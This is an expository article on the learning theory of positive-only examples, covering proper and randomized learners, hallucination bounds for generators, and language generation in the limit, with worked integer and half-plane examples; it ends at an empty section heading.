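Proper learners that see only positive examples sometimes need randomness, although learners in the PAC setting never do. Suppose the candidates are {0, 1}, {0, 2}, {0, 3} and so on, and the learner sees only 0s. The closure {0} is not a candidate, so the learner must add a second number. Without randomness it always adds the same one, and an opponent can choose a target set that excludes it. Choosing the number at random avoids this. For collections of bounded VC dimension, Ben-David and colleagues show that it is enough for the number of random bits to grow with the logarithm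 of 1/(εδ), ignoring smaller factors.

Often the data can supply the randomness. In the collection of {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i}, a deterministic learner can use the number of 1s in its sample as the third number. If 1s and 2s are equally likely, the number of 1s in 10,000 examples is usually within about 100 of 5,000, and no single count has a probability above 0.8%.

This works poorly when almost all the examples are the same. If a sample of 10,000 contains only two or three different examples, their number varies too little to spread the risk. A learner may do better to output a small candidate that omits those few examples. Ben-David and colleagues found a collection that deterministic learners can learn only by sometimes outputting a candidate that leaves out part of the sample. In PAC learning, by contrast, any candidate that fits all the examples is good enough.

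A proper learner without randomness therefore needs the closure of each single string to be a candidate, in addition to finite VC dimension and uniform exterior separability. Ben-David and colleagues prove in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that these three conditions are also sufficient if the universe is countable, meaning that one can list its members in order. The set of all strings is countable, so the three conditions are both necessary and sufficient for text.

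For some much larger universes, the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) do not determine the answer. The example is a fuller version of the collection in which each candidate is a large set A plus one extra element from a list b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. This version also includes every single-element set as a candidate. If the examples include many different elements of A, the closure is A, which is not a candidate. The learner must instead name "A plus bⱼ" for some j, and vary j from sample to sample so that an opponent cannot predict it.

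Whether it can do so depends on the size of A:

- If each element of A can have its own real number as a label, the learner can succeed. It chooses a threshold with a fair share of the examples on each side, counts the examples below it, and uses the threshold and the count to determine j. The count varies from sample to sample, so j does too.
- If A is large enough, every learner without randomness fails. For any rule that assigns a j to each sample of a given size, a theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado guarantees an infinite part of A on which the rule always gives the same j, as long as the sample has no repeats. An opponent draws the examples from that part and makes bⱼ invalid. The AI model GPT-6-Pro suggested using this theorem.

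Ben-David and colleagues choose an A of size ℵ_ω. The infinite sizes in increasing order start with ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, followed by ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, and ℵ_ω is the smallest size greater than all of these. The ZFC axioms do not determine whether there are more than ℵ_ω real numbers. A proper learner without randomness exists in some mathematical universes that satisfy the axioms, because there are more than ℵ_ω reals, but not in others, where ℵ_ω is large enough for the Erdős–Rado argument. Nobody can therefore prove or disprove from ZFC that this collection has such a learner, even though its VC dimension is only 2. A learner that uses randomness succeeds in every case.

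### What knowledge of the distribution recovers

Much of the difficulty in the two-sided model comes from requiring the learner to succeed under every distribution. In positive-and-unlabelled learning, the learner also receives unlabelled samples from D, the distribution that determines its error. For example, a hospital may have records of confirmed cases of a disease and records of untested patients.

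The learner can then choose the consistent hypothesis that covers the fewest unlabelled samples. Suppose K covers 30% of D. Apart from sampling error, the chosen hypothesis h covers no more than that, because the learner could also have chosen K. If h misses valid strings that make up 1% of D, the valid strings it includes make up 29%, which leaves at most 1% for invalid ones. The false positives therefore cannot exceed the omissions, and positive examples are enough to keep the omissions small. This works for every collection of finite VC dimension, including half-planes. Farnam Mansouri and Shai Ben-David showed in 2025 that, for some collections, no number of positive examples can replace the unlabelled samples.

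The unlabelled samples may come from a different population, such as another hospital's patients. The smoothed analysis of Lee and colleagues covers this case because it requires only that the true distribution never put much weight where the reference distribution puts little. If half the reference samples come from the true distribution and the other half from anywhere else, σ is at least 1/2. A learner with several possible reference distributions can also succeed if their number is bounded and at least one meets the requirement.

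With an imperfect reference, choosing the smallest consistent hypothesis no longer works. Suppose the reference distribution puts a third of its probability on each of three regions, X, Y and Z. One candidate hypothesis is X and Y together, and the other is X and Z together. All the positive examples come from X.

| If K is | True distribution | Error of "X and Y" | Error of "X and Z" | Error of X alone |
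|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | half X, half Z | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| X and Z | half X, half Y | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The examples and reference samples look the same in both rows, so a proper learner has to guess between the two candidates and is wrong half the time in at least one row. The closure, which is X alone, is correct in both rows. Lee and colleagues prove that proper learning is impossible in general in the smoothed model. Their algorithm repeatedly solves an optimisation problem and may output a set that is not a candidate.

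These methods keep the total error small, but they don't restore the one-sided guarantee. In the million-point example, if the distribution is known to be uniform, a learner can guess "everything" with an error of at most one in a million. But any unseen point could still be invalid, so only the 1,000 points in the sample are certain to be valid.

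## What a one-sided guarantee says about hallucination

Hanneke and colleagues write that generative models need one-sided error to avoid hallucinations. A one-sided guarantee is certainly sufficient. Suppose a learner has found a set h that contains no invalid string and misses at most ε of the probability under D, the distribution of valid text. A generator that outputs only members of h never hallucinates. A string drawn from D also has at least a 1 − ε chance of being one that the generator could produce, which is 99% when ε = 0.01.

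The argument concerns what the generator could output and doesn't restrict how often it outputs each string. A generator might output one member of h almost every time and the rest once in a billion tries. The allowance δ still applies, because after an unlucky sample h may contain invalid strings, which the generator may output.

### Why a small two-sided error gives no such protection

Suppose h contains all 1,000 valid strings and 9,000 invalid ones, and those 9,000 carry 1% of the test distribution. Then h has an error of 1%, but a generator that picks uniformly from h outputs an invalid string 90% of the time. Kalavasis and colleagues note in *PAC Learning to Sample* that a uniform generator's hallucination rate is the fraction of strings in h that are invalid, and does not depend on the test distribution.

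This can happen even when all strings are equally likely in the test. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so 9,000 false positives give an error of 0.86%. The empty set has an even lower error, 0.1%, although it gives a generator nothing to output. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012), in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation*, made this point about rare valid strings and concluded that a generator needs an error that is small relative to K, not relative to the universe. For a hallucination rate of 1% here, h could contain only about ten invalid strings, or 0.001% of the universe.

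A low classification error limits hallucination if the generator never gives any set of strings much more probability than the test distribution does. If the generator gave every set at most twice its test probability, a 1% error would keep the hallucination rate at or below 2%. But the uniform generator gives the invalid strings 90 times their test probability, and a learner with only valid examples cannot measure that ratio on invalid strings.

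The problem also disappears if the universe is finite and the valid examples are uniform over K. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the learner can then choose the smallest consistent hypothesis, h. As in learning with unlabelled samples, its false positives cannot outnumber its omissions. If K has 1,000 strings and h misses ten of them, the uniform generator over h is wrong at most 1% of the time. Up to logarithmic factors, a number of examples equal to the VC dimension divided by ε is enough. But the argument works only if the examples are uniform. If 100 common strings have 99% of the probability under D, a hypothesis could contain those 100 and 900 invalid strings. It would miss only 1% of D, but its uniform generator would be wrong 90% of the time.

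### Valid output without learning

A generator can avoid hallucination without learning much. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a model that always outputs "I am a language model". A generator that returns random training examples also produces only valid text, but Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, dismiss this as overfitting.

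Forbidding a generator to repeat training examples does not make hallucination much harder to avoid. Suppose the set K of valid points is a half-plane and the learner has seen two points in it. Every point on the segment between them is valid, so a generator can output endlessly many new valid points. But half-planes cannot be learned with one-sided error, and if D is uniform on a circle inside K, the segment has probability zero under D. Avoiding hallucination is therefore a strictly weaker requirement than learning with one-sided error, and the remark by Hanneke and colleagues holds only for generators that must also cover most of D.

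The segment is safe because of the geometry of half-planes, and arbitrary facts have no such structure. Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that if true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that gives any probability to unseen statements hallucinates with high probability.

### Never, rarely or eventually

Papers on "non-hallucinating" generators prove guarantees of quite different strength.

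| Guarantee | Possible errors in a million outputs |
|---|---|
| No invalid output at all | none |
| Hallucination rate of at most 1% | about 10,000 |
| Validity from some unknown time onward | any number, if that time has not yet come |

The first two usually hold with probability 1 − δ over the training sample.

De and colleagues explain why they accept a small error rate. Suppose K is either the set of 101-bit strings with more ones than zeros or the same set with one string missing. No efficient learner can tell these cases apart. A generator that picks uniformly from the full set has a hallucination rate below one in 10³⁰ in either case. To be certain that every output is valid, it would have to avoid every unseen string with exactly 51 ones, since any of them could be the missing one. Those strings make up about 16% of K.

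An engineer can also test whether the rate of invalid outputs is below a given bound. If a judge checks 300 random outputs and finds them all valid, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, because a generator with a higher rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues point out in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense* that no number of checks can confirm a rate of exactly zero.

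The last row of the table includes generation in the limit. In the statistical version that Kalavasis and colleagues study in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, the chance that training produces a faulty generator tends to zero as the sample grows, but the speed depends on the unknown K and D. A developer therefore can't conclude from having a trillion examples that the model is safe. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* covers generators that never stop making errors but whose errors make up a bounded share of outputs over time. A low share can be misleading, because a generator that repeats one valid string 99 times for every new falsehood has an error rate of only 1%.

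### What truthful training text cannot settle

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) study how to bound the hallucination rate with finite samples. They define this rate as the probability that the generator produces something outside K, the set of facts. All the training text is true, and the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a generator whose rate is below ε.

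A generator can limit hallucination by imitating the training distribution closely. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. The training distribution gives falsehoods probability zero, so a generator within distance ε of it gives them total probability at most ε. But a learner can't always get that close, and its actual distance is unknown.

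Wu and colleagues also consider a learner that must choose from a fixed class of models, such as all possible settings of one neural network. They call this learner proper. (For set learners, "proper" meant naming a candidate language.) A proper learner can fail even when the class contains only two models. Suppose one model outputs only members of a set A₁, the other outputs only members of A₂, and all the training text comes from a third set A. The text gives no reason to prefer either model. An opponent can then make the outputs of the model the learner is more likely to choose false and the other model's outputs true. The learner has at least an even chance of picking a model that is always wrong, although the class contains one that is always right.

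That training text overlapped with neither model, so Wu and colleagues construct a harder case in which it overlaps with both. The strings are now points between 0 and 1. One model picks uniformly from the left half and the other from the right half. In one possible world, the facts are the whole left half plus a large finite scatter of random points on the right, and half the training examples come from each part. In the other world, the sides are reversed. With 1,000 training examples and a scatter of far more than two million points, the sample probably contains no repeats, and a sample without repeats is equally likely in both worlds. So in at least one world, the learner has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing the wrong model. The correct model's hallucination rate is zero, but the wrong model's is 100%, because a finite scatter has no length and a uniform choice almost surely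 misses it.

### Which assumption restores learnability

An improper learner may output any distribution, so it can copy the training set and never hallucinate. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues also require the generator to be at least as informative as the training distribution. The measure of informativeness could be entropy, which is higher for more varied output, or the probability of producing something outside the training set.

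An improper learner can provably meet both requirements if the set of facts K belongs to a known collection of finite VC dimension d. Up to a constant factor, (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. The learner considers only generators that put at most ε of their probability outside each hypothesis consistent with the examples, and picks the most informative of these generators. Since K is one of the consistent hypotheses, the chosen generator's hallucination rate is at most ε. After enough examples, every consistent hypothesis also covers nearly all of the training distribution, so the training distribution is itself a permitted generator and the learner's choice is at least as informative.

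This condition concerns the VC dimension of the collection itself, not of its intersections, so half-planes satisfy it. Suppose 1,000 valid examples lie at random around a circle. A line with all the examples on its valid side can cut off only part of the arc between two neighbouring examples, and the longest such arc is typically about 0.75% of the circle. A generator that samples uniformly from the whole circle therefore hallucinates at most about 0.75% of the time, whichever consistent half-plane is K. A learner that tolerates a small error rate can thus cover a distribution that a one-sided learner would almost entirely miss.

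Finite VC dimension can still be very large. If there is one true birthday sentence for each of eight billion people, and the candidates allow every combination of dates, the VC dimension is eight billion. With ε = 0.01, the bound is at least hundreds of billions of examples, ignoring constants. Wu and colleagues show that some collections need a number of examples proportional to d/ε. Others are much easier, even when their VC dimension is not small. If every candidate contains the same million strings and the candidates differ only on a thousand others, the VC dimension is 1,000, but a generator can avoid errors by producing only the shared million.

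The learner also searches over all distributions, which may be impractical. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis and colleagues give an example based on digital signatures, using a construction that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found. The valid strings are messages with a correct signature. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but an efficient learner that produced new valid strings from examples would be forging signatures. If a suitable signature scheme is secure, no such learner exists.

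### Learners with a fixed class of models

A finite VC dimension is not enough for proper learners. In another example from Wu and colleagues, two candidate sets of 100 facts have one fact in common, and each set has a model that picks uniformly from it. If the training text only ever repeats the shared fact, a proper learner has to guess between the two models, and a wrong guess gives a hallucination rate of 99%. An improper learner could repeat only the shared fact.

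The training text must therefore be informative enough to guide the choice of model. Wu and colleagues require that for every ε there is some ξ above zero such that a single model has a hallucination rate of at most ε against every candidate that misses at most ξ of the training distribution. The example fails this condition because neither candidate misses any of the text and no model is safe for both. If the text covered the first set evenly, the second candidate would miss 99% of it, and the first model would be a safe choice. When the condition holds, the earlier bound applies with ξ in place of ε, so learning can require many training examples if ξ is small.

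The condition also requires the class to contain a suitable model, and an engineer can't assume that it does. Hanneke and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense* with models that are uniform over a rectangle. Suppose the valid region is an L shape, made of two strips 0.1 wide along the left and bottom edges of a unit square. Maximum likelihood selects the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, which is close to the full square, 81% of which is invalid. A rectangle that fills one strip is always valid but covers only 53% of the valid region.

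### When the truth is not among the candidates

All the positive results above assume that K is in the candidate collection. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) similarly assumes that the valid region belongs to a collection of finite VC dimension, even though its learner can also ask whether particular strings are valid.

Suppose the candidates are again all integers and the multiples of 2, 4 and 5, but the truth is the multiples of 4 except 12. After 4, 8 and 20, the closure is the multiples of 4, so the learner treats 12 as certain to be valid, and no later positive example will correct it. Adding a candidate for each multiple of 4 that leaves out only that number would put the truth on the list, but the closure would then shrink to the sample, as in the million-point example. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the truth, but it leaves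 the learner with less that it can safely output.

*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops the assumption and counts a string as valid if the data distribution can produce it. It shows that for every generator there is a distribution on which the generator's chance of error is close to 1 at infinitely many sample sizes. Finding the candidate that best covers the data does not help, because that candidate may contain infinitely many invalid strings.

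They also show that finite collections need only a weaker assumption, that at least one candidate lies entirely inside the set of valid strings, which may also contain any number of other strings. The chance of error then falls exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose the truth is the multiples of 4 together with 7. Once 7 appears, "all integers" is the only consistent hypothesis, so the closure contains every number and the cautious learner may output invalid ones. A learner can instead count how many of each candidate's members, starting from the first, have appeared without a gap. The run 4, 8, 12, 16 keeps growing, while the counts for the other three candidates stay at zero because their first members, 1, 2 and 5, never appear. The learner can therefore settle on the multiples of 4, even though 7 shows that they are not all of K.

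## Generating valid strings without identifying the language

In the theory of learning in the limit, an opponent chooses the order of the examples, but the learner may make any finite number of mistakes. Under these rules, a learner can often produce valid strings without ever being able to identify their language.

### The game

An adversary chooses the target language K from the candidate collection and lists its strings one at a time. It may use any order and repeat strings, but every string in K must appear eventually. After each string the learner gives an answer, and nobody tells it whether the answer is right. The game has two versions:

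- In identification in the limit, the answer is the name of a candidate. The learner succeeds if, from some step onward, it always names K.
- In generation in the limit, the answer is a string. The learner succeeds if, from some step onward, every answer is a string in K that the adversary has not yet listed.

Mark Gold studied identification in 1967, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced generation in 2024. The learner receives the same information in both versions, and only the required answer differs.

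### Why identification can fail

Gold proved that no learner, however much computing power it has, can identify every regular language. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the difficulty with arithmetic progressions of integers, and a small part of their example is enough here. The candidates are the set of all integers and the sets "all integers from −s up" for s = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

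Suppose some learner could identify all of these. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner answers "all integers from 0 up". The learner must eventually give this answer, because it would be correct if the adversary continued this way forever. The adversary then lists −1 and continues upward from where it stopped, until the learner answers "all integers from −1 up". The adversary then lists −2, and so on. In total, the adversary lists every integer, so K is the set of all integers, but the learner has given infinitely many wrong answers.

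In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when identification is possible. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) restate her condition for countable collections in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*. Every candidate language L must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings from L such that no other candidate lying entirely inside L contains them all.

In the example, "all integers from −7 up" has the tell-tale {−7}. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member. The candidate that starts at that member, or at 0 if the member is positive, contains the whole finite set and is a proper subset of the set of all integers.

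When every candidate has a tell-tale, the learner can answer with the first candidate on the list that is consistent and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. K eventually meets both conditions, so the learner can then be wrong only by choosing an earlier candidate. If an earlier candidate lacks some string of K, it becomes inconsistent once the adversary lists that string. If it contains all of K and other strings too, its tell-tale never fully appears, because otherwise K would contain the tell-tale and be a proper subset of the candidate, which the definition forbids. The learner therefore settles on K.

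Every finite collection of languages meets Angluin's condition, but few infinite collections of interest do. In a finite collection, a tell-tale for a language L can consist of one string for each candidate that is a proper subset of L, chosen from the strings of L that the candidate lacks.

### Two strategies for generation that fall short

Generation is easy in the example where identification fails. Once −3 has appeared, every consistent candidate contains −2, −1, 0 and all larger integers, so the learner can output any of these that the adversary has not listed. It can do this even though it will never find out whether K is all integers.

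Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. Their result covers any collection whose languages each have a finite description, such as a grammar or a program, because one can list the descriptions in order of length. Two natural strategies do not achieve generation in the limit.

One approach is to guess the candidates in order, generating from the first on the list until an example contradicts it, then moving to the next. This can fail on the earlier list of all integers, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 5 when K is the multiples of 4. No example contradicts "all integers", so the learner never moves on and may output 1 at every step. Putting smaller languages first would help here, but some collections can't be ordered that way. In the identification example, infinitely many candidates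 lie inside the set of all integers, so they can't all come before it on a list.

The other strategy is to output new strings from the closure, which are certain to be valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a collection in which the closure never contains a new string. The candidates are all sets made up of an upward arithmetic progression and a finite set of extra integers. For any sample and any integer j outside it, the sample together with all integers above j is a candidate that does not contain j. Every unseen integer is therefore missing from some consistent candidate, so the closure is only the sample.

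A generator can succeed on this collection by taking the two largest numbers seen so far and continuing with the same gap. Suppose K is 100, 104, 108 and so on, with 3, 50 and 201 as extras. After 100, 104 and 201, the two largest numbers are 104 and 201, so the generator outputs 298, which is invalid. But there are only finitely many extras. Once the adversary has listed two members of the progression above 201, such as 204 and 212, the two largest numbers always belong to the progression. The generator then outputs 220, and that output and all later ones are valid, although none of the generator's outputs is ever certain to be valid.

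### Critical languages

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method also goes beyond the closure. At a given step, they call a candidate critical if it is consistent with the sample and is contained in every earlier consistent candidate on the list. The first consistent candidate is always critical because there are no earlier ones.

At step t the generator examines the first t candidates on the list and finds the last critical one among them. It outputs the first string in that language that the adversary has not listed. If none of the t candidates is consistent, it outputs anything. The proof that it eventually stops making mistakes has three steps:

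1. K becomes critical and remains so. Only finitely many candidates come before K. Each one that does not contain all of K lacks some string of K, and becomes permanently inconsistent when the adversary lists that string. After finitely many steps, every consistent candidate before K therefore contains K.
2. Critical languages form a chain. If two languages are critical, the later one lies inside the earlier one, by definition.
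3. Once K is critical and t has reached K's position on the list, the last critical language is either K itself or a later one, which must lie inside K. All its strings are then valid, and because it is infinite, it always contains one that the adversary has not listed.

The generator never learns which language in the chain is K. Going too far down the chain is safe, but it can leave the generator with an ever smaller part of K.

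With the four candidates in the order above, suppose the adversary lists 4, 8, 20 and 6.

| Step | New example | Candidates examined | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | all integers | all integers | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | the above and the multiples of 2 | multiples of 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | the above and the multiples of 4 | multiples of 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | all four | multiples of 2 | 2 |

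After {4, 8, 20}, the three languages examined are all consistent, and each is a subset of the one before, so the generator uses the smallest, the multiples of 4. Once 6 is listed, that language is no longer consistent, and the generator returns to the even numbers, whose first unlisted member is 2. If K is the even numbers, the generator's only mistake in the table is the 1 at the first step. Under this rule, the generator can repeat a string until the adversary lists it, but a small change prevents this.

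Finding critical languages means checking whether one infinite language lies inside another, which a computer can't do by testing strings one at a time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this with a version of the generator that only looks up whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. It compares the candidates on the first m strings of the universe and increases m until it finds a new string to output. As m grows, a language that looked critical may turn out not to be, and the generator then falls back to an earlier one. This can happen at most t − 1 times in step t, so the search ends. The papers call these lookups "membership queries", but each one checks a string against a specified candidate. The generator can't look up whether a string is in K, because it doesn't know which candidate K is.

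The method also works with prompts. At each step the adversary supplies an example and a prompt, and the generator must output an unlisted string of K that begins with that prompt. The generator searches the last critical language for an unlisted string with that beginning. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this succeeds in the limit if every candidate contains arbitrarily long continuations of every prompt, even when no example has begun with the given prompt.

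### What "in the limit" withholds

The theorem puts no bound on when the mistakes end. Suppose K is the multiples of 5, the last language on the list, and the adversary begins with 20, 40, 60 and 80. All four candidates are consistent. The language of multiples of 5 is not critical, because it does not lie inside the multiples of 2. The last critical language is therefore the multiples of 4, and the generator outputs 4, which is invalid. It will keep outputting 4 as long as the adversary lists only multiples of 20. Its outputs become valid only after an odd multiple of 5 appears and rules out both the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 4.

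The generator also receives no sign that it has stopped making mistakes. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) compare this with engineering practice, where developers track measurements during training to decide when a model is ready to use. They define a stricter goal, certifiable generation, in which the generator outputs an infinite set of strings instead of a single one and must at some point correctly declare that the whole set is valid.

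Only strings in the closure are certain to be valid, so certifiable generation is possible exactly when the closure eventually becomes infinite for every choice of K among the candidates and every order the adversary can use. With the four sets of integers, the closure is infinite from the first example. With progressions and extras, the closure never contains anything new, so a generator can eventually produce only valid outputs but can never certify that it is doing so.

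Mansouri and colleagues also study stable generation, in which the generator must eventually settle on one infinite set of valid strings but need not detect that it has settled. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, who introduced this goal, showed that it is impossible for some countable collections. One example is the collection containing the set of all positive integers and every set that omits exactly one of them. A generator that outputs "every number larger than any seen so far" makes no mistakes once the adversary has shown a number larger than the missing one, but its output keeps changing as larger numbers appear.

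No generator can do better on this collection. Suppose one always settled. Then after some finite sample, its output would stay the same whatever further positive integers appeared, because otherwise an adversary could make it change infinitely often while listing all the positive integers. The settled output is an infinite set, so it contains some number x that is not in the sample. The adversary can let K be the set that omits x and continue by listing the rest of K, and the generator's output will contain the invalid number x forever.

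### Bounds on the number of examples

Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of guarantee by what the required number of different examples may depend on.

| Guarantee | What the number may depend on |
|---|---|
| Uniform generation | the collection |
| Non-uniform generation | the collection and K |
| Generation in the limit | the collection, K and the order of the examples |

Uniform generation is the only one of these that lets a developer know beforehand how many examples are enough. Li and colleagues show that this number depends on the closure dimension, the largest number of different examples that can have a finite closure. If the closure dimension is d, any d + 1 different examples have an infinite closure, and the generator can safely output new strings from it. If there is no largest number, no uniform bound exists, because after any number of examples the adversary may be able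 to complete a finite closure by listing the rest of it. Any new string the generator outputs next is then missing from some consistent candidate, which may be K.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a finite collection always has a uniform bound. It has only finitely many groups of candidates, so their finite intersections have a maximum size. If that maximum is ten strings, any eleven distinct examples must have an infinite closure. Identification allows no such bound, even with two candidates. If the candidates are the set of all integers and the set of even numbers, the adversary can list a million even numbers and still choose either set as K.

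Some infinite collections allow only a non-uniform bound. Li and colleagues split the positive integers into the blocks {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on. Each block has two candidates, one that adds all the negative even numbers and one that adds all the negative odd numbers. If K contains the block of length 1,000, the adversary can start with those 1,000 numbers, which belong to both candidates. The next new example must be negative, and whether it is even or odd identifies K. For this K, 1,001 examples are enough, but a longer block needs more, so no single number works for the whole collection.

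Every countable collection has at least a non-uniform generator. Li and colleagues proved this, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) proved it independently. Its algorithm is a more selective version of the closure. It goes through the first t candidates in order and intersects the consistent ones, skipping any that would make the running intersection finite. It then outputs a new string from the intersection.

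The only risk is that the algorithm skips K. When it reaches K, the intersection it tests contains every example, because only consistent candidates are intersected. Let m be the size of the largest finite intersection of K with any group of candidates listed before it, or 0 if there is none. Once there are more than m different examples, the intersection has more than m strings, so it must be infinite and the algorithm keeps K. The running intersection then stays inside K, so the algorithm makes no mistakes once the number of different examples exceeds m and is at least K's position on the list.

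For the sequence 20, 40, 60, 80, the running intersection of all four candidates is the multiples of 20, so the algorithm correctly outputs a new multiple of 20. The multiples of 5 are fourth on the list and have only infinite intersections with the others, so four examples are enough in any order.

To do this, the algorithm must be able to tell whether an intersection is infinite. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that lookups alone are not enough, even for collections of two languages. In their proof, the adversary constructs the two languages during the game. It puts every string it lists in both languages, and every other string that the generator looks up or outputs in only one. Whenever the generator outputs a new string, the adversary can declare the language without that string to be K, so it can force a mistake after any number of examples. A generator that searches forever for a shared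 string also fails, because it never answers.

The generator could succeed if it could tell whether the two languages share infinitely many strings. If they do, it can search for a new shared string and be sure of finding one. If they share only ten, for example, it can wait for eleven different examples, since only one of the languages can contain them all. But for context-free languages, the kind used to define the syntax of programming languages, no algorithm can always determine whether two languages share infinitely many strings.

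Both kinds of bound hold even if the adversary never lists all of K, so a generator that has seen enough examples can continue without new ones and treat its own outputs as examples.

All these generators store every example. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, consider a generator that has access only to the current example. They show that one exists for every countable collection if the adversary repeats each string only finitely often and the generator outputs an infinite set of strings. Without the limit on repetition, the adversary could keep returning to one string that causes a mistake. The generator outputs an infinite set because, without memory, it could not check whether a single output string had already appeared.

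### Collections too large to list

The theorem for countable collections does not extend to all collections. Suppose K may be any of the uncountably many infinite sets of positive integers. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025), in *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, explain how an adversary can then make every output wrong. The adversary lists 1, and after that always lists a number larger than every number listed or output so far. If the generator answers 2, the adversary lists 3. If the generator then answers 10, the adversary lists 11. K is then {1, 3, 11, …}, and each of the generator's outputs is either a number that the adversary has already listed or one that it will never list.

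An uncountable collection of languages can still be easy to generate from. Li and colleagues give the example of all languages that consist of every integer up to 0 plus any set of positive integers. There are uncountably many of these languages, but a generator can output negative integers, which belong to all of them.

Two collections can each be easy to generate from while their union is impossible to generate from. Hanneke and colleagues first try a pair of collections that fails to show this. One collection has all languages that contain every negative integer and infinitely many positive ones, and the other has the same languages with the signs reversed. No language in either collection contains zero. A generator can handle the union by comparing how far the lists −1, −2, −3, … and 1, 2, 3, … have appeared without a gap, and continuing the longer one. If K lacks some positive integer,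 the positive list stops growing at that gap while the negative list grows forever.

They then make the two collections harder to tell apart. A language in the first may now omit finitely many negative integers, and it must omit infinitely many positive ones. The second is again the mirror image. Each collection is still easy separately. For the first, the generator outputs ever lower negative numbers and eventually passes all the missing ones. For the two together, the adversary can defeat any generator by alternating between two activities:

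- It lists the negative integers in order, −1, −2, −3 and so on, until the generator outputs an unlisted negative number. If the generator never does, K omits every positive integer that the adversary has not listed, and every output from then on is wrong.
- It then lists positive integers in order, first skipping at least one number and everything that the generator has output, until the generator outputs an unlisted positive number. If the generator never does, K contains all but finitely many positive integers and only finitely many negative ones, and again every output from then on is wrong.

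If the alternation goes on forever, the adversary lists every negative integer and skips infinitely many positive ones, so K is in the first collection. Each time the adversary returns to the negative integers, the generator has just output a positive number that the adversary will never list, so the generator makes infinitely many mistakes.

No general method can merge two successful generators, each for its own collection of languages, into one that covers both collections. Hanneke and colleagues show that this remains true even if one collection is countable and the other has a uniform generator that needs no examples. PAC learning differs because the union of two collections with finite VC dimension always has finite VC dimension.

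### Finite witnesses

*Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (Li, Han and colleagues, September 2026) identifies the property that determines which collections have generators, since neither size nor a division into easy parts does. Each candidate L is assigned a witness, which is a finite set of strings from L. A candidate is active for a given sample if it is consistent with the sample and the sample contains its whole witness. Generation in the limit is possible exactly when one can choose the witnesses so that, for every finite sample with any active candidates, the intersection of all the active candidates is infinite.

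This is sufficient because K's witness eventually appears, and K is active from then on. The generator outputs an unlisted string that all the active candidates share, so that string must be in K.

To prove that the condition is necessary, Li and colleagues convert any successful generator into one that ignores the order and repetition of examples. They show that each candidate L then has a finite witness such that, given any finite sample that contains the witness and lies inside L, the generator outputs a new string of L. Suppose that for some sample the active candidates had only a finite set C in common. C contains the sample, and therefore all the witnesses, and it lies inside every active candidate. Given C as its sample, the generator would have to output a string that belongs to all of those candidates but not to C, which is impossible because C contains every string they share.

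A witness is a weaker requirement than Angluin's tell-tale. The tell-tale of L must rule out every candidate that is a proper subset of L, but a witness can leave several candidates active forever if they share enough strings.

The condition also gives a short proof of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem. For each earlier candidate on the list that does not contain all of candidate i, the witness for candidate i includes a string that rules out that earlier candidate. The witness also includes enough other strings to bring its total to at least i. For example, {5, 10, 15, 20} works for the multiples of 5, which are fourth on the list, because 5 rules out the multiples of 2 and of 4. With n different examples, only the first n candidates can be active, and the last active one is contained in all the others. Every string in that infinite language therefore belongs to all the active candidates.

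The first pair of collections that Hanneke and colleagues tried has a generator and shows how witnesses work in an uncountable case. A language that contains every negative integer and whose smallest missing positive integer is 5 can have the witness {−1, −2, −3, −4, −5}. A language that contains every positive integer and whose first missing negative integer is −j can have the witness {1, …, j}. Both languages can be active only if each contains the other's witness, which would require j to be both less than 5 and greater than 5. Therefore, only languages of the same kind can be active together, and they share either all the negative integers or all the positive ones. The set of all nonzero integers is of both kinds and can have an empty witness. No choice of witnesses works for the harder pair.

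Li and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on witness size works for the easier pair, but that one string per candidate is enough in any countable collection. Even a one-string witness doesn't limit the number of examples needed, because the adversary can delay that string for an arbitrarily long time. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex in developing the proofs and checked the characterisation in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

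## Why full breadth and validity conflict

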